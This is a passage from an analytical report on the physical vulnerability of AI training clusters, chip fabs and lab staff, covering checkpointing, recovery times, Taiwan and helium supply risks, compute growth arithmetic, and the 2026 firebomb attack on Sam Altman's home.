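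Salpekar and colleagues' remedy is to train several copies of the model side by side, each on thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only its own copy has to restart, and the others carry on. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the productive share to 80%. They measured the stalls on about 98,000 chips but tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256, so the effect on quality is less certain.

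Labs are therefore well practised at recovering from the loss of a few machines. An attack that damaged one rack might delay a run no longer than an ordinary hardware fault. But these recovery methods depend on the rest of the site working and spare machines being ready. Wan and colleagues note that a run on tens of thousands of chips has far too few spares to replace all its machines. Recovering from 419 small interruptions is poor evidence that a lab could cope with losing a building.

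Hidden faults take longer to deal with than obvious ones. On a cluster of about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving wrong numbers to seven machines, and some of the investigations took several days. Covert sabotage could cause similar delays.

### What checkpoints save

A checkpoint limits the loss to the work done since the last save. Saving more often reduces that loss, but the file can run to several terabytes, and *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that frequent saves slow the training down. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes, or 100 training steps, as typical intervals when a lab saves to remote storage. *SPARe* repeats a formula from earlier work for the interval that keeps a cluster training for the largest share of the time:

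*T*c = *T*s + √(*T*s² + 2*T*s(*T*f + *T*r))

Here *T*c is the interval between checkpoints, *T*s the time a save takes, *T*f the average time between failures and *T*r the time a restart takes. If a save takes half a minute and a restart ten minutes, the lab should save about every 14 minutes when failures come every three hours, and about every 6 minutes when they come every 18 minutes.

Ordinary breakdowns thus give labs a strong reason to save checkpoints often, but no reason to send every copy far away. ByteDance's system can save at every step while slowing the run by less than 0.9%. It keeps the backups on other machines in the same job, which protects well against a broken server but not against a fire that destroys the whole site. After an attack, the lab has to go back to the last surviving checkpoint, which it may have copied to another site hours or days earlier.

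Finished models are harder to destroy because a lab that runs a model in several data centres has a copy of the weights in each. An attack on the training cluster delays the next model but leaves the current one working.

### One lost day and one lost year

A simple formula shows how much the surviving checkpoint matters compared with the hardware. Let *R* be the cluster's rate of work, *t*c the time since the last surviving checkpoint and *t*r the time until equal capacity is available. Then

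lost compute = *R* × (*t*c + *t*r)

The example below uses invented assumptions. The cluster has 100,000 chips. A chip-day is the work one chip does in a day, so the cluster does 100,000 chip-days of work each day. The lab saves a checkpoint on site every 30 minutes and copies one to a distant site once a day. The run is 60 days old when it stops, just before the next save or copy is due.

| Case | Age of last surviving checkpoint | Wait for equal capacity | Lost compute (chip-days) |
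|---|---|---|---|
| One-day outage, nothing damaged | 30 minutes | 1 day | about 102,000 |
| Site destroyed, other cluster ready in a week | 1 day | 7 days | 800,000 |
| Site destroyed, other cluster ready in a week, no distant copy | 60 days | 7 days | 6.7 million |
| Site destroyed, no replacement for a year | 1 day | 365 days | 36.6 million |
| Site destroyed, no replacement for a year, no distant copy | 60 days | 365 days | 42.5 million |

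A lab without its hardware for a year loses about 360 times as much computing as it would in a one-day outage. Even if it finds another cluster within a week, it loses nearly as much chip time as Meta's whole Llama 3 run, which took about 885,000 chip-days.

The distant copy saves 5.9 million chip-days whether the lab waits a week or a year for another cluster. That is 88% of what it would otherwise lose with a one-week wait, but only 14% with a one-year wait. Copies are cheap and every lab should have them, but they don't shorten the wait for hardware.

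The formula overstates the loss when part of the site survives. If the lab could restart on half the chips after a week, the loss over the year would fall from 36.6 million chip-days to about 18.7 million. The formula also understates the loss when the lab moves the run to another cluster, because very few chips sit idle. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* explains that AI hardware is scarce and costs so much more than its electricity that owners have to run it around the clock. A lab that finds 100,000 chips within a week has usually taken them from another training run, its researchers' experiments or its paying users, so the loss shifts to that work.

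Cloud services avoid much of this problem because their customers can move one at a time. When MiroHost lost its data centre in Kyiv, only about one in 20 of its customers suffered, Interfax-Ukraine reports, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. A lab would have to reserve a second cluster as large as the first to get the same protection. Smaller sites close to users can take over some everyday work, but Mint notes that they can't replace the clusters that train advanced models.

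A training run is hard to move, but it tolerates a short interruption better than a cloud service does because no customer is waiting for the next step. A one-day stoppage delays the model by a day, while a one-day outage at a bank prevents its customers from paying for things.

### Training across several sites

Frontier companies use several campuses, and some already spread a single training run across more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the companies haven't published the distances between their sites. Companies split runs mainly because it is easier to find power for several medium-sized sites than for one enormous one. Whether splitting a run also protects it depends on how engineers divide the work.

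If every chip has to take part in every step, a second site makes the run more fragile. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month and that the outages are independent. The chance that at least one site fails is then

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

or almost 2%, and either failure stops everything. If each site trains its own copy of the model, as in Meta's design, the other can in principle carry on at a lower speed.

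Salpekar and colleagues say that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably spans multiple datacenter buildings. They keep each copy of the model inside one building, because a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. That layout might allow a training run to survive the loss of a building. But their results concern ordinary breakdowns, and their buildings are close together, so a regional power cut or a determined attacker could affect several of them.

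Greater distance between sites would help against both, but it slows training. *CrossPipe* (2025) identifies communication between regions as the main difficulty, and *GeoPipe* (2025) reports that slow links between sites substantially degrade performance. The methods in such papers are promising, but the tests are small. *GeoPipe*, for example, used 64 chips in three data centres.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment, because sites dropped out during training. Researchers trained a small model on three supercomputers that exchanged updates only once every 1,000 steps, so communication added just 6% to the work. Sites dropped out four times, but the system did not lose or repeat any block of training data. However, the model predicted text less well than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 compared with 28.2 (lower is better).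 The paper describes the value of cross-site training today as "operational rather than competitive".

That is a serious drawback for a lab racing its competitors, but perhaps acceptable for one that has just lost its main site and wants to continue with what it has left. The result comes from one small model trained once through its data, so the effect might be smaller or larger for a frontier model. The large labs may also have better unpublished methods.

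Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is easier to divide between sites. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system in which one data centre updates the model while another makes the attempts. The second site needs a fresh copy of the weights after each update. With the paper's method, the first chips to receive the copy wait 2.5 seconds, and the others copy it locally in under half a second. Losing the second site slows training because the model has fewer attempts to learn from. The lab still depends on the first site, since the updates stop if it fails.

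### How long a replacement takes

To restore a destroyed cluster, the owner needs a usable building, a power supply, cooling and chips. The owner can arrange these at the same time, so the slowest one largely determines the recovery time. If the chips would arrive in four months but the electrical equipment in fourteen, paying extra to get the chips sooner would not speed up the recovery.

Replacing a whole site takes up to two years, according to Epoch AI's figures. Repairing a damaged one should be faster, because it already has permits, a grid connection and perhaps much of its structure. The year assumed in the example above is plausible for heavy damage at a very large site. It is longer than the six months that experts guessed for Yandex's equipment, but the estimate is untested.

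Several signs point to long waits. The Institute for Progress says that supply chains for gas power plants have little spare capacity. The Information's *AI Infrastructure* reported in November 2025 that deadlines for bringing AI servers online were slipping or close to it. According to Sofi (2026), *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, President Trump issued two determinations in April on grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. He issued them under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support domestic production of things it considers essential. This is good evidence of shortages, but it doesn't give the delivery time for a particular order.

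A large company might wait much less than a new customer for replacements, because it can divert equipment ordered for its next site to the damaged one. A lab with several campuses under construction could restore its capacity in months. The next site would then open later, so the company would postpone part of the loss rather than avoid it. Governments could also give the owner priority over other buyers, who would then wait longer.

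### Gladstone AI's claim about the cost of an attack

An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of action for more than six months, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, made the claim in April 2025. Long waits for parts are central to it. The public version of the report leaves out the method of attack and the equipment concerned.

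The claim comes from a visit to a working AI data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One of the operators estimated that a strike could cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had all the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security replied, "A year? Six months at least." Both were informed, and the head of security had no obvious reason to make his own site look weak. But the claim rests on one person's cost estimate and another's guess about repairs. Nobody tested either, and outsiders can't check the details.

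The two prices also don't measure the same thing. The $2 billion is the value of the facility, while the attack would put it out of use and leave most of it standing. Suppose that the facility loses its value evenly over five years. Six idle months would then waste

$2 billion × 0.5 / 5 = $200 million

plus the cost of repairs and whatever the delay costs the lab. That is still 10,000 times the $20,000, so the general point survives the correction. The attacker's real costs are higher than the price of the materials, however. They include finding someone with the skill, the chance that the attack fails and the risk of prison or retaliation. Those costs may explain why something apparently so cheap hasn't happened at a leading American site.

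Press coverage has added little independent support. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds one story from the authors, about an attack that would have shut down a similar data centre for months had it succeeded, but names neither the company nor the site. OpenAI told Perrigo that the criticisms of its security appeared outdated, while Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an outside expert, agreed that the labs were badly matched against Chinese intelligence. Both were talking about the theft of models. The OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* repeats the claim, but software wrote it from the press reports.

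The 2026 strikes make a long stoppage after a small attack more plausible, since several sites were out of use for weeks or months. They don't confirm the price of such an attack, or show that someone could do the same in peacetime without an army's help. Harris and Harris also expect China, which makes many of the parts, to slow deliveries to American sites, but they give no evidence that this had begun.

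Their most useful finding may be that, according to one of the operators, "simple and cheap add-ons" could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. The visit took place two years ago, and the authors say they gave fuller details to people who could act on them. Some sites may have fixed the weakness since then, and their operators would have little reason to announce it.

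## How exposed are chip fabs, and what would losing one do?

A lab that loses a cluster has to buy new chips, so its recovery also depends on the fabs. No publicly known attack has physically damaged a leading-edge fab, so the evidence on how fabs fail and recover comes from earthquakes, a fire, a power cut, contaminated materials and several Ukrainian strikes on an older Russian chip plant.

### How a fab works

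Designers such as Nvidia send a fab the detailed layout of a chip, and the fab builds many copies at once on a wafer, a thin slice of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch some of the material away and implant other elements, then start again on the next layer. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the silicon has to be extremely pure and smooth because defects lower the yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that work.

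Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, so a tremor can spoil the wafers inside a machine and knock the machine out of adjustment. A speck of dust can be far larger than the features on the chip, so fabs filter their air and purify their water and chemicals. Many steps also need a steady vacuum or temperature, and a power cut interrupts them all at once. Engineers then have to inspect and recalibrate the machines before restarting them, so an outage of minutes can halt production for days.

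The amount of work at risk follows from the length of the process. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in the twelve months that supplied the AI chips of 2025, about 90% of them at TSMC. That is roughly 250,000 TSMC wafers a month, so if each takes three months,

wafers in progress = 250,000 × 3 = 750,000

One accident is very unlikely to ruin all the wafers TSMC is processing, because its plants are in several cities and wafers waiting in sealed boxes between steps often survive a shock that ruins those inside the machines.

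### Taiwan's share, and what Arizona, Japan and Korea can make

TSMC makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but an exact share for Taiwan is harder to find. The often-quoted 92%, from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, is Taiwan's share of all the most advanced chipmaking capacity in 2019, before TSMC had built anything in Arizona. TSMC's 90% share of advanced production is a better current figure, but it includes Arizona and covers phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips.

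An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins the two. The leading method is TSMC's CoWoS, which Epoch AI describes as placing the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity.

Packaging and memory limit AI chip production more than logic dies do. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If an accident destroyed a fifth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, the company could in principle still make every planned AI chip by postponing phone processors, although Apple might object and a design can't move freely between production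 lines. Losing a fifth of its packaging capacity would cut AI chip output by nearly a fifth, because there are almost no other orders to postpone. The 12% figure is probably higher by now, since AI chip sales have kept growing quickly, but there should still be some logic capacity to divert from other products.

TSMC can add packaging lines fairly quickly. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that put CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost a fivefold increase. This suggests that a damaged packaging plant would be easier to replace than a damaged logic fab, provided the machines were available.

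TSMC's first Arizona fab has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. At the beginning of 2026, TSMC planned volume production at its second Arizona fab for the second half of 2027. But the Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby, and in late 2025 it expected production to start in early 2028. Until Arizona has its own packaging at scale, losing Taiwan would leave it with unpackaged chips and few ways to finish them.

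Japan makes few leading logic chips. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in production since the end of 2024, uses older processes suited to making chips for cars and cameras. In February 2026 TSMC told the Japanese government that it intended to make 3-nanometre chips at a second fab there. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state support, was aiming to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

South Korea matters mainly for memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM largely at home, while Micron relies heavily on plants in Japan and Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Samsung also makes advanced logic chips and could take some orders if TSMC stopped production. Chip designers would first have to adapt their chips to Samsung's process, which usually takes a year or more.

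### Accidents and how long fabs took to recover

| Event | What happened | Reported loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Days without power at the Hsinchu science park | Several hundred million dollars across the park | A few weeks for most fabs |
| Samsung, Texas, February 2021 | A winter storm cut the power | About 71,000 wafers, worth roughly $270–360 million | Over a month |
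| Renesas, Japan, March 2021 | A fire damaged 23 machines | Up to about $220 million in sales | 97 days |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan, early 2022 | Contaminated materials at two sites | About 7 exabytes of memory for Western Digital alone | About a month |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Machines stopped and some wafers ruined | About $92 million for TSMC | Three days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Tens of thousands of wafers ruined or affected | About $161 million for TSMC | Production resumed within days |

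Taiwan's 1999 earthquake killed about 2,400 people. It did little structural damage to the fabs, which were far from the epicentre, but they couldn't run without power, and computer memory prices rose sharply worldwide. In April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake since then, with a magnitude of 7.2 on the local scale. TSMC said that over 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The company had kept its power and had spent 25 years making its plants more resistant to earthquakes.

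The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more because it was closer to the company's advanced fabs in the south. TSMC's revenue that quarter was still within the range it had forecast before the earthquake. Both losses were small compared with the value of the wafers in progress. If a finished wafer is worth about $15,000 and the average one is halfway through production, TSMC's 750,000 unfinished wafers would be worth over $5 billion.

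A much smaller fire at Renesas, a Japanese company whose chips go mainly into cars, took much longer to recover from. It burned about 5% of one clean room and injured nobody. Production restarted after four weeks but returned to its previous level only on 24 June 2021, more than three months after the fire, even though the Japanese government pressed equipment makers to give Renesas priority and carmakers sent engineers. If several fabs burned at once, they would compete for the same machines and technicians.

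In February 2022, Kioxia and Western Digital announced that impure materials had affected production at the plants they share, which make flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones and computers. The contamination damaged no buildings, but Western Digital alone lost enough memory to put a terabyte in each of about seven million laptops. Nobody has suggested that this was deliberate. But a fault in the materials can keep ruining wafers until someone finds it, so covert sabotage at a fab could do more harm than an open attack that stopped a few machines.

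No accident has destroyed an entire modern leading-edge fab, so construction times are the best guide to how long a replacement would take. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production three and a half years later, after trouble with labour and permits. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. A very large data centre, by comparison, takes two years or less. A rebuilt fab would also need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the kind used for the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that SK Hynix alone ordered $7.9 billion worth of them in March 2026. A new buyer might therefore have to wait unless others gave up their places.

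### Strikes on a Russian chip plant

Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Kremniy El, a chip plant in Bryansk, about 100 km from the border. Verkkouutiset's *Täysosuma Ukrainalta* reports that a drone attack in January 2025 temporarily stopped production, and another that April started a large fire. Ukraine's military said it hit the plant with Storm Shadow cruise missiles in March 2026. UNN's *In Russia, the "Kremniy El Group" plant* reports that the Russian news outlet ASTRA confirmed from footage of the city that the plant was hit. The regional governor said that six people were killed and 37 injured, though it isn't clear how many of them were at the plant. On 7 July Ukraine's General Staff announced another hit but had not yet assessed the damage.

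Nobody outside Russia knows how much production the plant lost. Adevărul's *Ucrainenii s-au răzbunat pentru atacul asupra orașului Harkov* cites military analysts who think that the March strike seriously disrupted production and that sanctions will make specialised equipment hard to replace. Their view is plausible, but none of them had seen inside the building. Ukraine attacked the plant again in July, which suggests it believed the plant was still working or could be repaired.

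Kremniy El makes over 1,200 kinds of component, and more than 90% of its output goes to the arms industry, according to Verkkouutiset. Ukraine attacked it because its parts go into missiles and air-defence systems. A fab that makes AI chips has less direct military use, but as armed forces come to rely on AI, an enemy might also see it as a military target. The plant's technology is decades behind TSMC's, so its repair times would tell us little about a modern fab even if Russia published them. The deaths in March are more relevant, because a large fab employs thousands of people in shifts day and night, and a missile that hit one could kill many more than the strikes on data centres did.

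### The Gulf war and helium

Fabs can also lose supplies because of a war thousands of kilometres away. Around the start of March 2026, Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, the gas complex that produces Qatar's helium, and took about 30% of the world's helium supply off the market. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals, and there is no good substitute. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reports that around 200 of the special containers used to carry helium were stranded in the Strait of Hormuz.

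Asia's chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea bought nearly 65% of its helium there in 2025 (Jacobs, *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*). Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar that year, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea also got 90% of its bromine, another chipmaking material, from Israel, which was fighting in the same war.

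Yet the shortage seems to have had little effect on AI chip production. SK Hynix said in March that it had enough helium in stock and had other suppliers, and TSMC expected no notable effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Companies have reasons to reassure their customers, but later shipments support these statements. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. Logic dies leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so some of the dies in those chips must have been made after the Gulf supply stopped.

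Price is probably part of the explanation. Helium prices had risen 40% to 100% by late March, but helium is a very small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so fabs could outbid most other buyers. The shortage may therefore have mainly affected hospitals and laboratories, which also need the gas.

The chipmakers also changed helium suppliers. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China temporarily banned its own helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, reads as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. Qatar's damaged production lines may take years to rebuild. The US supply is out of reach of Iranian missiles, but relying on it again leaves Asian fabs dependent on one country, as Wang (2026) warned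 in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. A hurricane or an export dispute could now cause a similar problem.

The episode is mildly reassuring about losing one source of a single material that is also available elsewhere. A blockade of Taiwan would be harder to withstand because it could cut off many materials at once, along with the imported fuel that generates most of the island's electricity.

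### Is a Taiwan conflict the main danger?

Many people who write about AI chips consider a war over Taiwan the greatest threat to chip fabs. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes. An article published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, argues that a war would "paralyze the global AI ecosystem" because the island is a single point of failure for the whole field. The argument depends more on how much damage a war would do than on how often such events happen. An earthquake stops some machines for days, while a war could close every fab and packaging plant on the island for years, and a lab could do nothing about it.

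Forecasts of when China might invade Taiwan have a poor record. The CIRSD article cites predictions in Washington of an invasion by 2027 or even 2025, and 2025 passed without one. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't prove the danger is small, since an event with a 5% chance each year usually won't happen in a given year. "Paralyze" is also too strong, at least at first, because chips already running in Wisconsin would keep running during a war in Taiwan.

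A different objection is that China could inspect or turn back ships without invading or firing at anything. The fabs would survive, but they might have to stop for lack of fuel and chemicals. Once the ships returned, the fabs could restart much sooner than bombed ones could. An analyst who considers only invasion will therefore underestimate how likely a stoppage is and overestimate how long it would last.

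Those who are less worried often rely on the "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. They argue that an attack would hurt China, which needs Taiwan's chips too, and bring in powerful opponents that also depend on them. Seizing the fabs wouldn't help China. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost China almost 17% of its yearly output and the United States almost 7%.

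Critics answer that governments sometimes accept large economic losses for political aims. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were close trading partners. If China's leaders decided that they were about to lose Taiwan permanently, losing access to its chips might matter very little to them. The fabs also deter an attack only if the attacker expects it to disrupt chip production. A leader who expected a quick surrender might think the fabs would keep running.

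The United States depends on Taiwan for AI chips more than China does. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. American export controls have reduced China's access further, and in November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. A Chinese government that cared mainly about the AI race might conclude that a halt in Taiwan's production would hurt its rival more. But Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so China would still be a long way behind even if the halt were complete. China's civilian industries would also lose the ordinary chips that they still buy from Taiwan in large quantities.

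The new American fabs would limit the damage from a war over Taiwan, but some people there fear that the fabs will also weaken America's reason to prevent one. The effect is probably small for now, because so much of the production and packaging is still on the island.

On balance, a conflict over Taiwan is the most serious physical danger to the supply of AI chips, because nothing else could plausibly stop so much of it for so long. The silicon shield may make that conflict less likely, but nobody can measure by how much, and labs and chipmakers do not control it. In an ordinary year, an earthquake is much more likely to stop a fab than military action.

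### Stock and flow

Fabs add to the world's stock of computing power, while a cluster is part of that stock. Suppose that installed AI compute doubles every year and that all production of new chips stops for six months. Existing clusters keep running, so the stock stays at its starting level of 1. Without the halt it would have grown to 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The shortfall is

1 − 1/1.41 = 0.29

or 29% below trend. If an attacker destroys a cluster with 5% of the stock instead, the world loses 5% at once. The fab halt is nearly six times as costly by the end of the six months, but on its first day it costs nothing.

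For a stock that multiplies by *g* each year and a halt of *T* years, the general formula is

shortfall = 1 − 1/*g*ᵀ

If AI computing capacity doubles every year, after about 27 days the halt in chip production would reduce capacity by more than the loss of the cluster would. A three-day stoppage like TSMC's in 2024 would reduce capacity by about half a percent, even if it halted every AI chip fab in the world.

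Recovery depends on how fast production resumes. If the fabs restart at the rate at which they stopped and then grow as before, the stock stays six months behind, which is 29% below trend. If they restart at the rate they would have reached without the halt, the missing chips become a smaller share of the total as it grows, and the stock is 21% below trend a year after the halt began and 10% below after two years. This second case requires companies to keep building fabs during the halt, which seems optimistic after a war but reasonable after a supply problem. Even if nobody replaces the destroyed cluster, that loss falls from 5% of the trend to 2.5% after a year.

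The stock is actually growing faster than that. Epoch AI's latest figure, from November 2026, is a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity in a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on sales from 2022 to 2025, was 3.3-fold a year (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), but it includes the surge of 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI puts the growth in quarterly additions since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, so the lower rates are the better guide to the near future.

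| Length of a complete halt | Stock doubles yearly | Stock grows 2.6-fold yearly | Stock grows 3.3-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% below trend | 8% | 9% |
| 3 months | 16% | 21% | 26% |
| 6 months | 29% | 38% | 45% |
| 1 year | 50% | 62% | 70% |

At 2.6-fold growth, it takes only about 20 days for the halt to set the stock back as much as losing the cluster would. The faster the stock grows, the more an interruption in new chips matters compared with the loss of old ones. These percentages measure distance from a trend, so if the boom were about to slow anyway, a halt would cause a smaller loss than the table suggests.

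Inventories delay the shortage. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were operating. The rest were presumably in transit or waiting to be installed. Switching them all on would have increased operating capacity by 25% to 67% without any new chips.

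The gap corresponds to a lag of three to six months between sale and operation. Suppose chip deliveries stop for six months when the stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year. With a three-month lag, data centres spend the first three months installing chips they have already bought. Operating compute is 21% below trend when the six months end, and the shortfall peaks at 38% three months later. With a six-month lag, operating compute stays on trend for the whole halt and the shortage comes entirely afterwards.

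If only the logic fabs stop, the delay is longer, because dies that have already left the fab can still be packaged and shipped as finished chips for up to 16 weeks. Data centres would then first be affected about seven to ten months after the fabs stopped. A war in Taiwan would probably close the packaging plants too, leaving those dies unfinished.

The lag gives labs and governments time to respond, but it reduces the eventual loss only if owners install their chips faster, which they may be able to do. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If the whole industry eliminated a three-month lag during the halt, the largest shortfall would fall from 38% to 21%. The industry could make this gain only once, and some companies have already shortened their lag.

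If chip production stopped, frontier labs might be able to keep growing for a while even though the world's total compute could not. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If each had been quadrupling its compute every year, the two would have needed twice as much after six months, or 30% to 40% of a stock that had stopped growing. Rich labs could in principle stay on trend by renting machines from everyone else, but they would have to pay much more, and smaller companies, universities and hospitals would lose the use of those machines. If the halt lasted several years, the labs would run out of other users' machines to rent.

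The loss of a cluster falls much more heavily on one company. No site today has 5% of the world's compute. In May 2026 SpaceXAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, while the total sold should reach about 50 million by the end of the year if growth has continued at 2.6-fold. The site would then have just under 3% of the total. A site can hold a far larger share of the compute available to the lab that uses it. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, out of a total that Epoch AI tentatively puts at one million or more. Losing that site would have removed 3% or 4% of the world's operating compute and could have removed up to half of Anthropic's.

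## How much violence do AI lab staff face?

No targeted attack appears to have injured an employee of a frontier lab. But in April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and over the next few months San Francisco police dealt with several threats against OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Nearly all the public evidence comes from court and police records in that city. It probably misses many threats that companies handled themselves, and it is a poor guide to labs elsewhere, such as Google DeepMind in London.

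### The firebomb on 10 April

A firebomb set fire to an outer gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house early in the morning. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told the guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and recovered incendiary devices and a document. No one was injured at either place. Lozano and Oyekanmi note in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) that the federal complaint names neither Altman nor OpenAI, but both have confirmed that they were the targets.

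State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard at the house, attempted arson and other offences. Conviction on the state charges could bring 19 years to life in prison. A separate federal complaint (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) charges him with possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries up to 20. Federal registration law counts firebombs as firearms, so the firearm charge doesn't mean that he had a gun.

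According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the defendant travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of a major AI company. The complaint relies partly on the document in which he allegedly opposed AI, wrote of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Prosecutors say he was also carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

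He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best" and said he was in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The two sides disagree mainly about intent, which prosecutors have to prove for attempted murder. Prosecutors can point to the journey, the document and what the guards say he told them, while the defence can point to his illness and to a small fire at a gate. Officials hadn't said by May whether Altman was at home, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Altman's absence alone wouldn't defeat the charge, since a person can try to kill someone who turns out to be away.

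In July the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, which in California lets a defendant receive treatment instead of standing trial. His lawyers weren't seeking it at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. It isn't clear from press coverage what happened at that hearing, and there was no widely reported verdict by early December.

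Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the charges describe one attacker.

His online history would have given little warning. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, said he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though someone flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, condemned the attack. Many peaceful people, including some who work at the labs, also worry that AI could cause human extinction, so that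 belief alone is almost useless for predicting who will attack.

### The shots on 12 April

Two days later, officers responded to a report of possible gunfire before dawn. They found that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence at about that time, arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man, and seized three guns. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) gives no motive and doesn't mention Altman.

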